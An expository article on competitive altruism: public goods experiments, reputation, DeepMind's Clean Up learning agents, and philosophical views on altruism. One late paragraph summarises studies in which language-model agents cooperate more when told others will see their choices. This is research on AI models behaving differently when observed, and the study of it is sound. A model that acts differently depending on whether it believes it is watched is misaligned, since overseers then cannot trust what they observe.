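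Confusion therefore probably accounts for a good part of anonymous giving, but not all of it. In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) describe a mixture of confusion and social preferences as a widely accepted explanation, but note that the dispute is unresolved.

### Matching, fairness and the pleasure of giving

The main alternative to learning is conditional cooperation. Researchers usually identify conditional cooperators by asking people in advance how much they would give at each possible average contribution by the others. Hausladen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of such experiments that classified 61.3% of participants as conditional cooperators and 19.2% as free riders. Another 10.4% were "triangle" cooperators, who give more as others do, but only up to a point.

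Conditional cooperation can make contributions decline even if nobody learns how to earn more. Suppose one player in a group of four never gives, and each of the others gives the average of what their three groupmates gave in the previous round. If these three start by giving 10 tokens each, they give 6.7 in the next round, then 4.4, then 3.0. Grandjean, Lefebvre and Mantovani (2022) call such explanations "preference-based" because the players' preferences stay the same while their contributions fall.

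A concern for equality could make people match one another's contributions. In a model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, people dislike earning less than others and, usually less strongly, dislike earning more. If everyone else in the four-player game gives 10 tokens, a player who gives 9 instead of 10 gains 0.6 of a token and ends up one token ahead. That player will give the tenth token only if being one token ahead feels worse than losing 0.6 of a token.

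Contributing a token leaves a player 0.6 tokens worse off and gives the other three players 1.2 between them. People who want others to do well, whether or not the outcome is equal, will therefore find giving worthwhile if they value a token for someone else at more than half a token of their own. In this simple form, their choice doesn't depend on what the others give, so concern for others explains why people give but not why giving declines.

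Competitive altruism also implies that people should give more when their gifts do more good. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that, in games played once, people did not give significantly more when the return was higher. This is surprising because a higher return also makes giving cheaper. Only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task, but people are poor judges of their own understanding. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment, 72% gave a wrong answer when asked which contribution was most profitable, and only 3% said they didn't know.

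Economists call the pleasure of giving itself "warm glow". Someone who gives for this reason enjoys giving 5 tokens regardless of how much good the tokens do, which could explain why a higher return has so little effect. *Constructing the Field of Philanthropic and Nonprofit Studies* (2026) maps citations and lists the ten most central articles, the first of which set out this theory. Another of the ten treats prestige and warm glow as separate motives. A person can feel a warm glow without the audience that prestige requires.

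Warm glow is hard to test because it is compatible with almost any steady level of giving. Measures of people's concern for others offer a more demanding test. Ackermann and Murphy (2019), in *Explaining Cooperative Behavior in Public Goods Games*, measured participants' concern for others before the game and asked what they expected the others to give. Together, the two measures explained more than half of the variation in contributions. This is hard to reconcile with the view that contributions are just mistakes, although expectations may also predict what confused players give if they wrongly believe that the most profitable contribution depends on what others give.

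### Reputation without a choice of partner

All of these accounts can explain giving when nobody is watching. Indirect reciprocity, like competitive altruism, requires an audience, and its supporters have also tested it in public goods games. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) reviews several of these experiments, including one that Milinski published with Dirk Semmann and Hans-Jürgen Krambeck in 2002.

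The experimenters divided 114 students into groups of six, who played two games under fixed pseudonyms. In the public goods game, each player could put 2.50 marks into a pot or keep the money, and the experimenters doubled the pot and shared it equally. In the helping game, a player could give up 2.50 marks so that another received 4. The experimenters decided who could help whom, and ruled out direct repayment. Before deciding whether to help, players saw how the other person had behaved in both games.

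Ten groups alternated between the two games for 16 rounds, and their contributions to the public good stayed at their high starting level. The other nine groups began with eight public goods rounds in a row, and their contributions fell, as they usually do. In the groups that alternated, a player who had just refused to contribute was more likely to be refused help in the next round.

After round 16, all groups played only the public goods game, but the experimenters told only some groups about this in advance. Contributions fell in those groups but not in the others. Players evidently contributed because they expected to need help later.

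This result seriously challenges competitive altruism as an explanation of public giving. Players in the experiment could not choose partners, so they were not competing to be chosen, yet reputation was enough to keep contributions high. The result fits the weak form of competitive altruism, but indirect reciprocity explains it equally well. It is not evidence against escalation, because players could give only 2.50 marks or nothing and so could not outdo someone who had contributed.

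Under indirect reciprocity, people who refuse to help someone selfish can damage their own reputation. In another experiment, Milinski and colleagues secretly instructed one player in each group never to help anyone. Participants who refused to help this player then received less help themselves, even though everyone could see that the refusal was justified. Partner choice avoids this problem because people can pick someone better.

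Repayment may also be too small to explain generosity by itself. In a related experiment, players could donate to UNICEF, and the experimenters planted some who always donated and some who never did. Regular donors got back only about a third of a mark from other players for each mark donated. But they received eight votes in a mock election for the student council, compared with three for those who never donated. If people value such standing, they have a reason to give even when they aren't fully repaid.

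### What each account predicts

The table shows what each account predicts in its simplest form.

| Account | Anonymous game | Contributions become public | Players choose their partners | Last round | Gifts that help nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff-based learning | Giving starts by mistake and falls | No immediate change | No immediate change | No special drop | Some at first, then less |
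| Conditional cooperation | Giving follows what others give | Depends on the amounts, not the names | More, if players expect better partners | Drop only if players expect one | Follows what others give |
| Concern for others | Steady giving, higher when it does more good | No change | No change | No drop | None |
| Concern for equality | Giving follows what others give | Depends on the amounts, not the names | More, if players expect better partners | Drop only if players expect one | Enough to avoid ending up ahead |
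| Warm glow | Steady giving | No change | No change | No drop | Some, if it still feels like giving |
| Indirect reciprocity | None | More, if others can help later | No further change | Drop if no help can follow | None, unless good intentions earn help |
| Competitive altruism | None | More, if it brings benefits | More again | Drop if no benefit can follow | Some, if others see it |

No account predicts every finding. Learning and conditional cooperation both predict that contributions will decline in anonymous games, and learning also explains why they fall faster when players see their own earnings. Neither predicts that people will give more just because others can identify them. The two reputational accounts do, but they can't explain why anyone gives anonymously.

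Partner choice should distinguish competitive altruism from indirect reciprocity most clearly. Sylwester's players gave more when partners could choose whom to play with than when partners only knew what they had given, but Batistoni and colleagues found no reliable difference. Support for competitive altruism's more distinctive prediction is therefore mixed.

Both accounts predict that people will keep giving as long as a reward may follow, so the last round distinguishes them less well than it might seem to. Contributions held up at the end of Barclay's game, when players were about to choose partners, and also in the 2002 experiment, when players thought they might need help again.

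The useless gifts in Van Vugt and Hardy's experiments fit competitive altruism better, because students gave considerably more when their gifts were public. But they also gave to the useless fund in private, as one would expect if they were confused, felt a warm glow from giving, or did not want to end up ahead of those who had already given. Several motives probably influenced giving in the same experiment.

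### Habits from outside the laboratory

Supporters of competitive altruism could argue that people contribute in anonymous games out of habit. In everyday life others often find out who was generous, so people learn to be generous without checking each time whether anyone will know. They then do the same in an anonymous game until they learn from experience not to.

*Economic man in cross-cultural perspective* compares fifteen small-scale societies and reports that people were more generous in experimental games if their society benefited more from cooperation in everyday life, and if it was more involved in markets. This is some evidence that players bring expectations or habits from home, but it doesn't show that the habits concern reputation. A hunter may learn to cooperate because the job takes several people, without caring what others think of him.

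The black box results weaken the case for a habit of generosity. The players didn't know that anyone else was involved, yet they started by contributing around half of their coins, much like players in ordinary public goods games. People may just try an intermediate contribution when they are unsure, so the usual starting level doesn't require such a habit. The large gifts to computers don't require one either, although someone with a strong enough habit might give to a computer too.

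If the habit operates without thought, players should abandon it as soon as they notice that nobody can identify them. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004), in *Strategic investment in reputation*, gave each player two pseudonyms. One appeared in both the public goods game and the helping game, and the other only in the public goods game, so a good record under that name could not earn help later. According to Milinski, players cooperated much more under the name that carried over, so they evidently attended closely to what a reputation was worth.

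This doesn't rule out an initial habit, since the players may already have adjusted during the training rounds. But it suggests that any habit gives way quickly once the rules make the consequences of a reputation clear. Supporters of the habit explanation would then need to explain why participants in anonymous games, who have also read that nobody will identify them, give so much in the first few rounds.

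Psychologists have tried to detect such habits by comparing quick decisions with considered ones. *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* uses the common distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. If anonymous giving is an intuitive habit, people should give less after thinking it over. But reflection should not reduce giving when generosity benefits the giver, and according to the paper's title, it doesn't.

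Some players in Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment saw neither their earnings nor anyone else's contributions. Their gifts to computers still fell by 9 percentage points from a test before the game to one after it. A fading habit could explain this, but so could a better understanding of the rules, since players could reread the instructions at any time.

With this addition, competitive altruism becomes hard to tell apart from the learning account. Both now hold that people arrive with behaviour that doesn't suit the game, and that experience corrects it. Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite Barclay, one of the main theorists of competition for partners, among the sources of the idea that people are not well adapted to laboratory games. The habit would explain some of the early giving, and learning would explain why giving declines. The two accounts would then be complementary, and data from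 anonymous games could not show that competitive altruism was the better one.

### What the gossip experiment compared

Hughes and colleagues support their claim with a single study, *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, which Francesca Giardini and three colleagues published in 2021. The experiment took place in Valencia with 160 students in sessions of 16. Each student kept the same pseudonym, the name of a moon, throughout.

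A session had three phases:

- Students played ten rounds in groups of four, with 50 points each per round and a multiplier of 1.5. They saw what the others contributed. For five minutes afterwards, they could send messages about whether particular players cooperated.
- They played ten more rounds in new groups, followed by another five minutes of gossip.
- Two randomly selected leaders took turns choosing members until each had a group of eight. These groups then played a single round with a multiplier of 3.

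In the competitive sessions, which were half of the total, only the final group that contributed more received its earnings from the last game. In the other sessions, both groups did. Students knew the rules from the start, so in either treatment they could try to build a reputation that would appeal to the leaders.

Students contributed more in the competitive treatment. Based on the reported test statistics, a randomly drawn student from that treatment gave more, on average, than one from the other treatment about 60% of the time in the first ten rounds, 64% in the second ten and 82% in the final game, counting ties as half. If the treatment had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

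Giardini and colleagues also found that giving in the competitive treatment did not drop notably at the end, and that it was especially high relative to the other treatment in the last rounds before the leaders chose. Generous students in the competitive treatment also sent a larger share of true messages, which makes sense if they hoped to be chosen, because accurate gossip benefits people with a good record.

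These findings fit competitive altruism. When the losing group earns nothing, joining a strong group matters more, and students have more reason to impress the leaders. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of partner choice, because leaders chose members in both treatments. To measure it, Giardini and colleagues would have needed sessions in which a computer assigned students to the final groups.

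The treatments differed in the contest between groups, which could have raised contributions without any concern for reputation. The final game shows this most clearly. Nothing came after it, so students could no longer gain by impressing anyone, and competitive altruism gives them no reason to contribute. Yet the gap between treatments was widest in that game, with each of the ten groups in the competitive treatment giving more than any of the ten groups in the other.

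Students had a selfish reason to give in that round, because points they kept were worth nothing if their group lost and each point they contributed improved its chance of winning. Loyalty to the group may also have motivated them. Neither motive explains the smaller gap in the earlier rounds as directly, since those rounds paid out regardless of which group won later. Students may have been trying to impress the leaders, but the prospect of a contest may also have made them more cooperative. Conditional cooperation would then have spread any initial difference through each group.

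The statistical evidence for the earlier rounds is also weaker than it looks, because Giardini and colleagues compared the averages of individual students, who had spent ten rounds responding to the same three people. Each treatment had only five sessions, and students mixed within a session, so the 160 students provide much less information than 160 independent cases would.

Giardini and colleagues did not fit any rival model, such as payoff-based learning, conditional cooperation or warm glow, to their data. They claimed only to provide further evidence for competitive altruism, and their study supports that hypothesis without showing that it predicts contributions better than the others. Hughes and colleagues are more careful, accepting that models without a reputation motive might fit the data from their own experiment equally well.

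### Fitting rival models to the same data

Burton-Chellew, Nax and West compared models directly in an earlier paper, *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (2015). They fitted several rules to people's decisions in three versions of the game that gave players different amounts of information. Their learning rule, as they explained in an article for PsyPost, assumed that players keep changing their contributions in the same direction when their earnings rise and reverse direction when their earnings fall.

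This rule helped explain decisions in all three versions. A rule in which players judged success by how much the others earned didn't help explain them in any version. Conditional cooperation disappeared when the researchers made the consequences of contributing clearer. They concluded that if players had social preferences, these were more antisocial than prosocial.

An older comparison reached a different conclusion. In *Learning, signaling, and social preferences in public-good games*, Janssen and Ahn (2006) estimated a variety of learning models and theories of social preferences from experimental data. Players appeared to be belief learners, who revise their expectations of what others will do, and to account for the others' learning too. That could give even a selfish player a reason to contribute early, to encourage the others. Janssen and Ahn added that researchers still lacked a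 powerful method for choosing between such models.

Twenty years later, Hausladen and colleagues analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants and grouped players by how their contributions changed over time. Just over a fifth were "switchers", who frequently alternated between cooperating and holding back. Earlier classifications had left between 16% and 32% of players or observations unexplained, often labelling them "confused" or "other". So a model may predict a group's average contribution well but describe many of its members badly.

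None of these comparisons tests competitive altruism. All 237 published games that Burton-Chellew and West included had anonymous contributions, and the players Hausladen and colleagues studied saw only the average contribution of the others in their group, so nobody could become known as generous. Learning models have done well in games designed to exclude reputation, but this is little evidence of how well they would predict contributions in a village where everyone knows who contributed.

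Sylwester and Roberts came closest to a direct test when they compared partner choice with indirect reciprocity, but only the chosen partners could give anything back. A better experiment would independently vary whether players can identify each other, whether they can choose partners and whether partners can reciprocate. Researchers could then fit each model to some of the groups and see which best predicted contributions in the rest.

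## The reputation motive built into learning agents

Experimenters can control who sees a gift, but they have to infer why the giver made it. In a simulation, researchers can build in a motive and see what behaviour follows. To study competitive altruism this way, Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave artificial players an internal reward meant to represent concern for reputation and let them practise in a video game with a public good. They then compared these players with people playing much the same game.

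### A river and an orchard

The game, Clean Up, takes place on a 23-by-16 grid with an orchard and, some way off, a river. Five players score points by picking apples. Pollution keeps building up in the river, and the more there is, the more slowly apples grow back. A player can go and clean the river, which helps everyone but leaves that player less time to pick apples. The public good is the rate at which apples grow back, and players contribute to it by cleaning.

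At each step of the game, the probability that an apple grows back is

p × (D − F) / (D − A)

where F is the polluted share of the river. The probability reaches its maximum, p, when F falls to A, and growth stops when F rises to D. In the version for people, A was 30% and D was 60%, so apples grew back at half the maximum rate when 45% of the river was polluted.

Free riding does not always get a player more apples in Clean Up. Hughes and colleagues divided the people in their experiment into those who cleaned for at least 76 steps in an episode (one play of the game) and those who cleaned for fewer. The table shows how many apples a player picked on average.

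| | Other four all cleaned a lot | Other four all cleaned little |
|---|---|---|
| Player cleaned a lot | 372 | 150 |
| Player cleaned little | 466 | 110 |

In Clean Up, players did better by free riding when everyone else cleaned, but better by cleaning when nobody else did. Even a selfish player therefore has a reason to do some cleaning. In the standard game, keeping all the tokens is best whether or not the others contribute.

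### The reward rule

The artificial players, or agents, learned by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program chooses actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Each agent was a separate neural network that received an image of its surroundings and figures for how much the players had recently cleaned. It practised for 100 million steps, in groups drawn at random from a population of 120 agents.

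An agent rewarded only for apples resembles a payoff-based learner. Such agents usually fail to cooperate in Clean Up, because cleaning brings no immediate apples and most of the later benefit goes to others. Researchers therefore often add an internal reward, which comes from the agent's design and not from the game. The agent then learns to maximise the sum of the two rewards.

Hughes and colleagues used this internal reward:

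r_i = −α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's own recent contribution and c̄ is the group's average. Since max(x, 0) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, at most one of the two penalties applies at a time. The number α, about 2.7, sets the penalty for contributing less than average, and β, about 0.18, sets the penalty for contributing more. Hughes and colleagues interpret the larger penalty as an aversion to having a worse reputation than others, and the smaller one as an aversion to being exploited by free riders.

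Suppose the group average is 10. An agent that gives 8 is 2 below it and loses 2 × 2.7 = 5.4. An agent that gives 12 is 2 above it and loses 2 × 0.18 = 0.36. An agent that gives 10 loses nothing.

The internal reward is never positive, so an agent can get a positive total reward only by collecting apples. By the end of training, the penalties were also small compared with the reward from apples. Hughes and colleagues therefore think the penalties steered the agents toward discovering cleaning, which then brought them apples. They don't think the agents acquired a pure taste for altruism.

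This could start with one agent cleaning by chance. When none of five agents cleans, they all match the average of zero and incur no penalty. If one agent's contribution then rises to 10, the average rises to 2. That agent is 8 above the average and loses 8 × 0.18 = 1.44. The other four are each 2 below the average and lose 2 × 2.7 = 5.4, which they can reduce by cleaning too.

An agent's contribution, c, rises by 1 for every step the agent spends cleaning and loses 3% of its value at every step, so half of it is gone 23 steps after the agent stops. In the human game, where 2,000 steps took about two minutes, 23 steps would last less than a second and a half. As a stand-in for reputation, c is therefore closer to a record of who is cleaning now than to the lasting reputation villagers might use to choose a partner.

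### Rivalry or a norm

Hughes and colleagues' rule gives agents no reward for having the best reputation, so it is not the strong form of competitive altruism. Their description suggests otherwise, since they write that the agents prefer to have a higher reputation than others in their group. The table compares the rule with a made-up one that rewards being the best by adding 1 for each unit of reputation above the average and subtracting 1 for each unit below.

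| Contribution when the average is 10 | Rule used by Hughes and colleagues | Rule that rewards rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −5.4 | −2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | −0.36 | +2 |
| 14 | −0.72 | +4 |

Under the rivalry rule, every agent has a reason to contribute more than the others until the lost apples outweigh the gain. But the actual rule gives agents no internal reason to change if they all contribute the same amount, whether that amount is 20, 10 or nothing.

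The actual rule can still push contributions up a little, because it penalizes falling short 15 times as heavily as being ahead. Suppose an agent must choose its contribution before it knows the average, which could be anything from 5 to 15 with equal probability. If we ignore apples, giving 10 would bring an average penalty of 3.6, while giving 14.4 would bring one of only about 0.8. If every agent leaves a safety margin like this, the average rises. But the agents give extra to avoid falling short, and an agent that knows the average does best to match it.

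The rule therefore fits the part of competitive altruism that is about not looking less generous than others. This may make the rule more realistic, since Barclay's first experiment and Samek and Sheremeta's public goods games also suggested that coming last matters more than coming first.

However, the rule is just as good a description of someone who simply follows a norm. A person who thinks it fair to do an average share of the work, and feels bad about doing less, would have the same pattern of penalties without caring about reputation. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their model requires all agents to have common knowledge of a norm of spending time cleaning.

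Reputation depends on what others know about a person, but the rule also has no term for an audience. It bases an agent's penalty on what that agent knows about the others, so an agent that could see everyone else's cleaning while remaining invisible would incur the same penalties. This makes the rule look more like conditional cooperation than a concern for reputation.

A good reputation also doesn't bring the agents any of the benefits that competitive altruism is supposed to explain. They cannot choose partners, and their reward does not depend on any hidden quality that cleaning could reveal. The model can show how a motive would affect a group, but not why anyone would have it. Hughes and colleagues mention an earlier study in which simulated evolution shaped other altruistic internal rewards in Clean Up. These rewards did not evolve when an agent's fitness depended only on its own earnings,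 but could evolve when the fitness of group members was linked.

### How people and agents behaved

The human experiment had 120 participants, with an average age of 21.5, in 24 groups of five. Each group played seven two-minute episodes in which players were identifiable and seven in which they were anonymous. Half of the groups played the identifiable episodes first, and the other half played the anonymous ones first. Participants earned half a penny per point on top of a fixed payment of £15. The instructions used the word "dirt" for the pollution to avoid making people think about the environment.

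In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour, and coloured bars showed how much each of the five had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, a player's four groupmates all looked the same, and the player saw only their own bar.

Hughes and colleagues also tested their trained agents in 24 groups of five for seven episodes per condition.

| Average per group and episode | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
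|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Points earned | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Both people and agents cleaned more, earned more and had higher turn-taking scores when they were identifiable, and all these differences were statistically significant. The agents' totals are not directly comparable with the people's, because the agents' episodes had half as many steps and their apples grew more slowly.

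Anonymity reduced people's cooperation much less than Hughes and colleagues suggest when they write that it "destroys" human cooperation in this setting. Anonymous groups of people still did 85% as much cleaning as identifiable ones and earned 80% as many points. Anonymity had a larger effect on agents, with anonymous groups doing 71% as much cleaning and earning 56% as many points.

Anonymous groups also did not earn significantly less in their last episode than in their first. In standard public goods games, by contrast, contributions usually fall as players gain experience. The payoffs may explain the difference, since a player who learns from experience in Clean Up will find that some cleaning is worthwhile when the river is dirty.

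### Taking turns

Players in Clean Up can divide the work by each looking after their own stretch of the river or by taking turns going there. Hughes and colleagues found that players divided the river into territories less and took turns more when they were identifiable, and concluded that both people and agents solved the problem by taking turns.

They suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover than territories. A player in the orchard may see someone leave the river and then notice the apples thinning out, which makes it easy to learn when to clean. Territories work only if several players keep to separate areas at once, and agents that start by moving at random are unlikely to find this by chance.

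The evidence for turn-taking is much stronger for the agents than for the people. The score is 0 if one player makes every trip to the river and 1 if each player goes again only after the other four have gone. If five players went equally often but in random order, the score would average about 0.59. The people scored 0.62 and 0.58, which is close to that, while the identifiable agents scored 0.75, well above it. Some human groups may have rotated more than the average human scores suggest, because the score expected by chance is below 0.59 when one person does most of the cleaning.

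Groups that took turns more also earned more. In a statistical analysis of the human data, turn-taking accounted for 71 of the 245 extra points that groups earned when they were identifiable. This doesn't establish that turn-taking caused the gain, because groups that were good at the game for other reasons may also have shared the work more evenly.

### What else changed with identifiability

Some of the human evidence does point to reputation. After playing both versions, participants rated how concerned they had been about what others thought of their cleaning. On a seven-point scale, the average was 4.0 for the identifiable condition and 1.8 for the anonymous one. But by then they could easily have guessed what difference the researchers expected.

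The coloured bars make the comparison hard to interpret because they showed players how much the others had cleaned as well as making each player's own cleaning public. In the questionnaire, 94% of participants said they had paid attention to the five bars. A conditional cooperator who saw four tall bars might clean out of fairness, even if nobody could see their own bar. Hardy and Van Vugt's first study had the same problem, and a similar remedy here would be to show all five bars in both conditions but match them to players in only one.

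The bars may also have helped players coordinate. If all five are low, somebody needs to go to the river, and if two are high, a third player can safely stay in the orchard. This information helps a group whatever its members' motives. It matters less in a game played with tokens, where contributions don't have to be timed.

Fear of punishment could also explain the extra cleaning. Players could spend 4 points to take 40 from another player. They could do this in both conditions, but it is easier to punish a persistent free rider whose colour you recognise. Hughes and colleagues included punishment for consistency with earlier work and did not vary it, so the experiment cannot show how much of the extra cleaning the threat caused.

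Hughes and colleagues argue that other learning models of cooperation in Clean Up would not predict an effect of anonymity. One of these, published in 2019 by Tom Eccles and others, gives agents a reason to imitate how much their groupmates contribute. According to Hughes and colleagues, only the others' behaviour matters to such agents, not their identity. This argument is weak because the anonymous condition removed the bars as well as the identities, and an imitator needs the bars.

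### How anonymity entered the model

The agents' results provide even less independent support for the role of reputation. Hughes and colleagues simulated anonymity by adding a lot of noise to the information about contributions. They justify this by noting that people can briefly keep track of nearby players even when everyone looks the same. But the agents' internal reward is calculated from the same information, so the noise also distorted the motive.

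Much of the effect was therefore built in. The agents cooperate because of a penalty that compares their contributions with the average, and the anonymous condition makes that comparison unreliable, so it was very likely to affect their cleaning. A less obvious result is that a fairly small penalty can lead otherwise selfish learners to maintain a public good by taking turns.

Hughes and colleagues trained one population of 120 agents for each condition and then tested it in many episodes. Agents that learn together influence one another, so a second population trained under the same condition could settle into different habits. The small p-values show that these two populations behaved differently, but they do not measure how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

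McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) had already reported the same results in *Deep reinforcement learning models the emergent dynamics of human cooperation*. The rule, its parameters and the main statistics are identical, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Only the later paper presents the rule as a model of competitive altruism. In 2021, McKee and colleagues cited Hardy and Van Vugt but described the rule as a motivation for reputation and compared it to earlier models of how people respond to group norms.

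The two papers also describe the agents' anonymous condition differently. The earlier paper mentions no added noise and says that agents received no information about the cleaning of players more than nine squares away. These changes may have different effects. An agent that misses distant cleaners will tend to underestimate the average, which weakens the pressure to clean. Noise can make the average look too high or too low, although it also makes the penalty harder to learn from. Anyone repeating the simulation would need to know which description is correct.

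Hughes and colleagues accept that reputation may not be what sustains human cooperation in Clean Up, but point out that no other model has yet reproduced the difference between the two conditions. However, they didn't test any other rule under their anonymous condition.

The human data could provide a better test. If people follow the rule, those above the average should ease off. If they are trying to outdo one another, the leading cleaner should speed up when somebody catches up. The game recorded who was cleaning at every step, so researchers could look for either pattern without a new experiment.

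### Language models under observation

Other researchers have tested whether agents based on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, cooperate more when others can see what they do. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, had groups of ten agents play a public goods game for ten rounds. In the baseline games, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points a round when agents saw only the group's average, and showing each agent's contribution cancelled out this decline. As in Clean Up, however, the agents also learned more about one another. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, better isolated the effect of being seen. They had small models play single rounds of a two-player game and told them either that future opponents would see their choice or that it was anonymous. Publicity raised cooperation by 12 percentage points among models trained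 to reason step by step, but by only 4 among models trained mainly to follow instructions. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested more capable models in four games, including a public goods game. Showing agents the past choices of new partners raised average payoffs from 7% of the possible gain from cooperation to between 23% and 32%, compared with 59% when the same partners met repeatedly. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, found that disclosing past conduct had mixed effects on contributions by agents based on the newer models GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that labels showing each agent's model family, but nothing about its conduct, made groups more factional and less successful. Observation makes some language-model agents more cooperative, but the effect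 varies between models and settings, and none of these experiments tested whether agents try to outdo one another.

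## Whether giving for reputation counts as altruism

If generosity evolved through competitive altruism, generous people gained more from their reputations over a lifetime than they gave away, so their giving was not altruistic in the biologist's sense. It could still be altruistic in the everyday sense, which depends on what the giver wants.

Helping that ultimately benefits the helper need not have a selfish motive. Novakova, Machová and colleagues (2021) point out in *Looking Like a Million Dollars* that someone may help out of sympathy or because a norm requires it.

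Natural selection may even favour people who help without thinking about their reputation. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, suggest that one reason people help when nobody seems to be watching is that wrongly assuming they are alone can do them more harm than wrongly assuming they are watched. Suppose helping sets a person back 1 unit and being caught refusing sets them back 20. Helping is then the better choice whenever the chance of being caught is above 5%. People can seldom be that sure they are alone, so someone who likes helping may do as well as someone who checks for witnesses every time.

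Experiments that compare public with private giving rarely show whether a person's motive is selfish. Someone who gives more in public can have an unselfish motive. For example, a villager who cares only about the common drain has a reason to work on it where his neighbours can see him, because some of them may follow his example. Private giving doesn't rule out a selfish motive either, since a villager who cares only about his reputation may still work unseen out of habit.

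### Psychological egoism

Psychological egoists think nobody is ever altruistic in the everyday sense, because everyone ultimately aims only at their own good. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that people make gifts in the hope of gaining friendship, a reputation for charity, relief from the pain of compassion or a reward in heaven. The view is attractive because it can explain almost any apparent counterexample. Someone who gives in secret still avoids feeling guilty, and someone who dies for a friend may have been unable to face living after letting the friend die.

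Joseph Butler argued in his sermons of 1726 that the pleasure of helping others depends on other desires. Feeding a hungry person can please you only if you already wanted them to be fed. In *Unto Others* (1998), Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson objected that you might want the person to be fed only as a means to your own pleasure, just as you might want money only for what it buys.

Sober and Wilson preferred an argument from evolution. A parent who looks after a crying child only to relieve their own distress could relieve it by leaving the room. Leaving would not satisfy a parent who also wants the child to be well, so that parent is more reliable. Natural selection should therefore have produced some unselfish desires. An egoist can answer that selection might have made the distress impossible to escape, so the argument makes unselfish desires plausible without proving that people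 have them.

In an experiment that Daniel Batson and his colleagues published in 1981, 44 women watched another woman, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some would have to keep watching if they refused, while others could soon leave. The researchers expected the women to feel more sympathy if they believed Elaine was similar to them. Among those who could leave, 91% of the women who believed she was similar offered to take her place, compared with 18% of those who believed she was different. If the sympathetic women had just wanted to stop feeling upset, more of them should have left.

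They might still have worried about what the experimenter would think. A later study led by Jim Fultz (1986) addressed this by letting people offer to spend time with a lonely student, without anyone finding out if they declined. Those who felt more sympathy for her still offered more time. An egoist can say that they were avoiding guilt, but a wish for a good reputation does not explain the result. To look for the motive, then, researchers have to vary how much people care about the recipient as well as whether anyone is watching.

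### Kant on moral worth

Suppose a villager clears the drain to be admired. By the standard in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he does what duty requires, but his act has no moral worth. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. He acts rightly only by luck, since he would cheat his customers if that paid better.

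Van Vugt and Hardy found that students gave more in public, even to funds that could not benefit from the money. To the extent that the students wanted to look good, they had just as much reason to give when their giving helped no one.

Kant held that helping has moral worth only when a person does it because it is right. He applied this standard to people who help because they enjoy making others happy. He compared their sympathy to the love of honour, which deserves praise and encouragement but not esteem when it happens to serve the common interest.

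Many readers find Kant's view too severe. Michael Stocker (1976) imagined a friend who visits you in hospital and, you learn, came purely from duty. Most patients would rather have a visitor who wanted to see them. Barbara Herman (1981) defended Kant by arguing that a dutiful person may also be fond of the friend, provided duty is what moves them to act. On her reading, a giver may enjoy being admired, as long as that isn't why they give.

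The objection about luck is also stronger against reputation than against sympathy, because people who give to be admired are guided by whatever their audience happens to admire. People who give out of sympathy are at least responding to another person's need, though their sympathy can be partial or misguided.

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), judged acts separately from the people who do them. Someone who saves another from drowning does right even if he hopes to be paid, and his motive matters only to what we should think of him. This distinction fits public goods well, because a villager who clears a shared drain helps his neighbours equally whatever his motive. But the neighbours also need to know what sort of person he is when they decide whom to work with next time.

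Kant doubted that anyone could be certain of a motive, even their own, because what looks like duty may conceal self-love. If he is right, an experiment can show that reputation affected how much people gave, but not that any particular gift had moral worth.

### Virtue signalling

The accusation of virtue signalling raises the same worry about what people say. Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke, who prefer the term "grandstanding", define it in *Moral Grandstanding* (2016) as contributing to public moral discussion to convince others that one is morally respectable. Grandstanders may believe everything they say, but harm arises when many people use the discussion for this purpose. One person demands that a politician apologise, another demands a resignation to look more principled, and a third demands prison. Tosi and Warmke call this "ramping up", and it resembles the strong form of competitive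 altruism, with words in place of gifts. They argue that grandstanding polarises groups, exhausts people's capacity for outrage and makes them cynical about moral talk in general.

Neil Levy replied in *Virtue Signalling Is Virtuous* (2021) that showing others which norms we are committed to is a central and proper function of moral talk, because it helps people decide whom to trust. He added that such signals are evidence about morality. If many sensible people confidently condemn something, that is a reason to think it wrong, much as agreement among doctors is a reason to believe a diagnosis. Signallers are not necessarily hypocrites either, since a remark can signal virtue without the speaker intending it to.

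Levy is right that we shouldn't infer a speaker's aim from the function of the remark. But Tosi and Warmke's definition covers only speakers who want recognition, so this part of his reply doesn't apply to many of the people they criticise. His point about evidence is also weaker in those cases. If ten people repeat a popular view to win approval, their agreement is not much stronger evidence than one person's opinion would be.

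Competing with a rival is easier to defend in what people give than in what they say. A villager who digs for an extra hour to outdo a rival still leaves a clearer drain, whereas exaggerating his outrage for the same reason would make the discussion less accurate.

### Why sincerity may be the better signal

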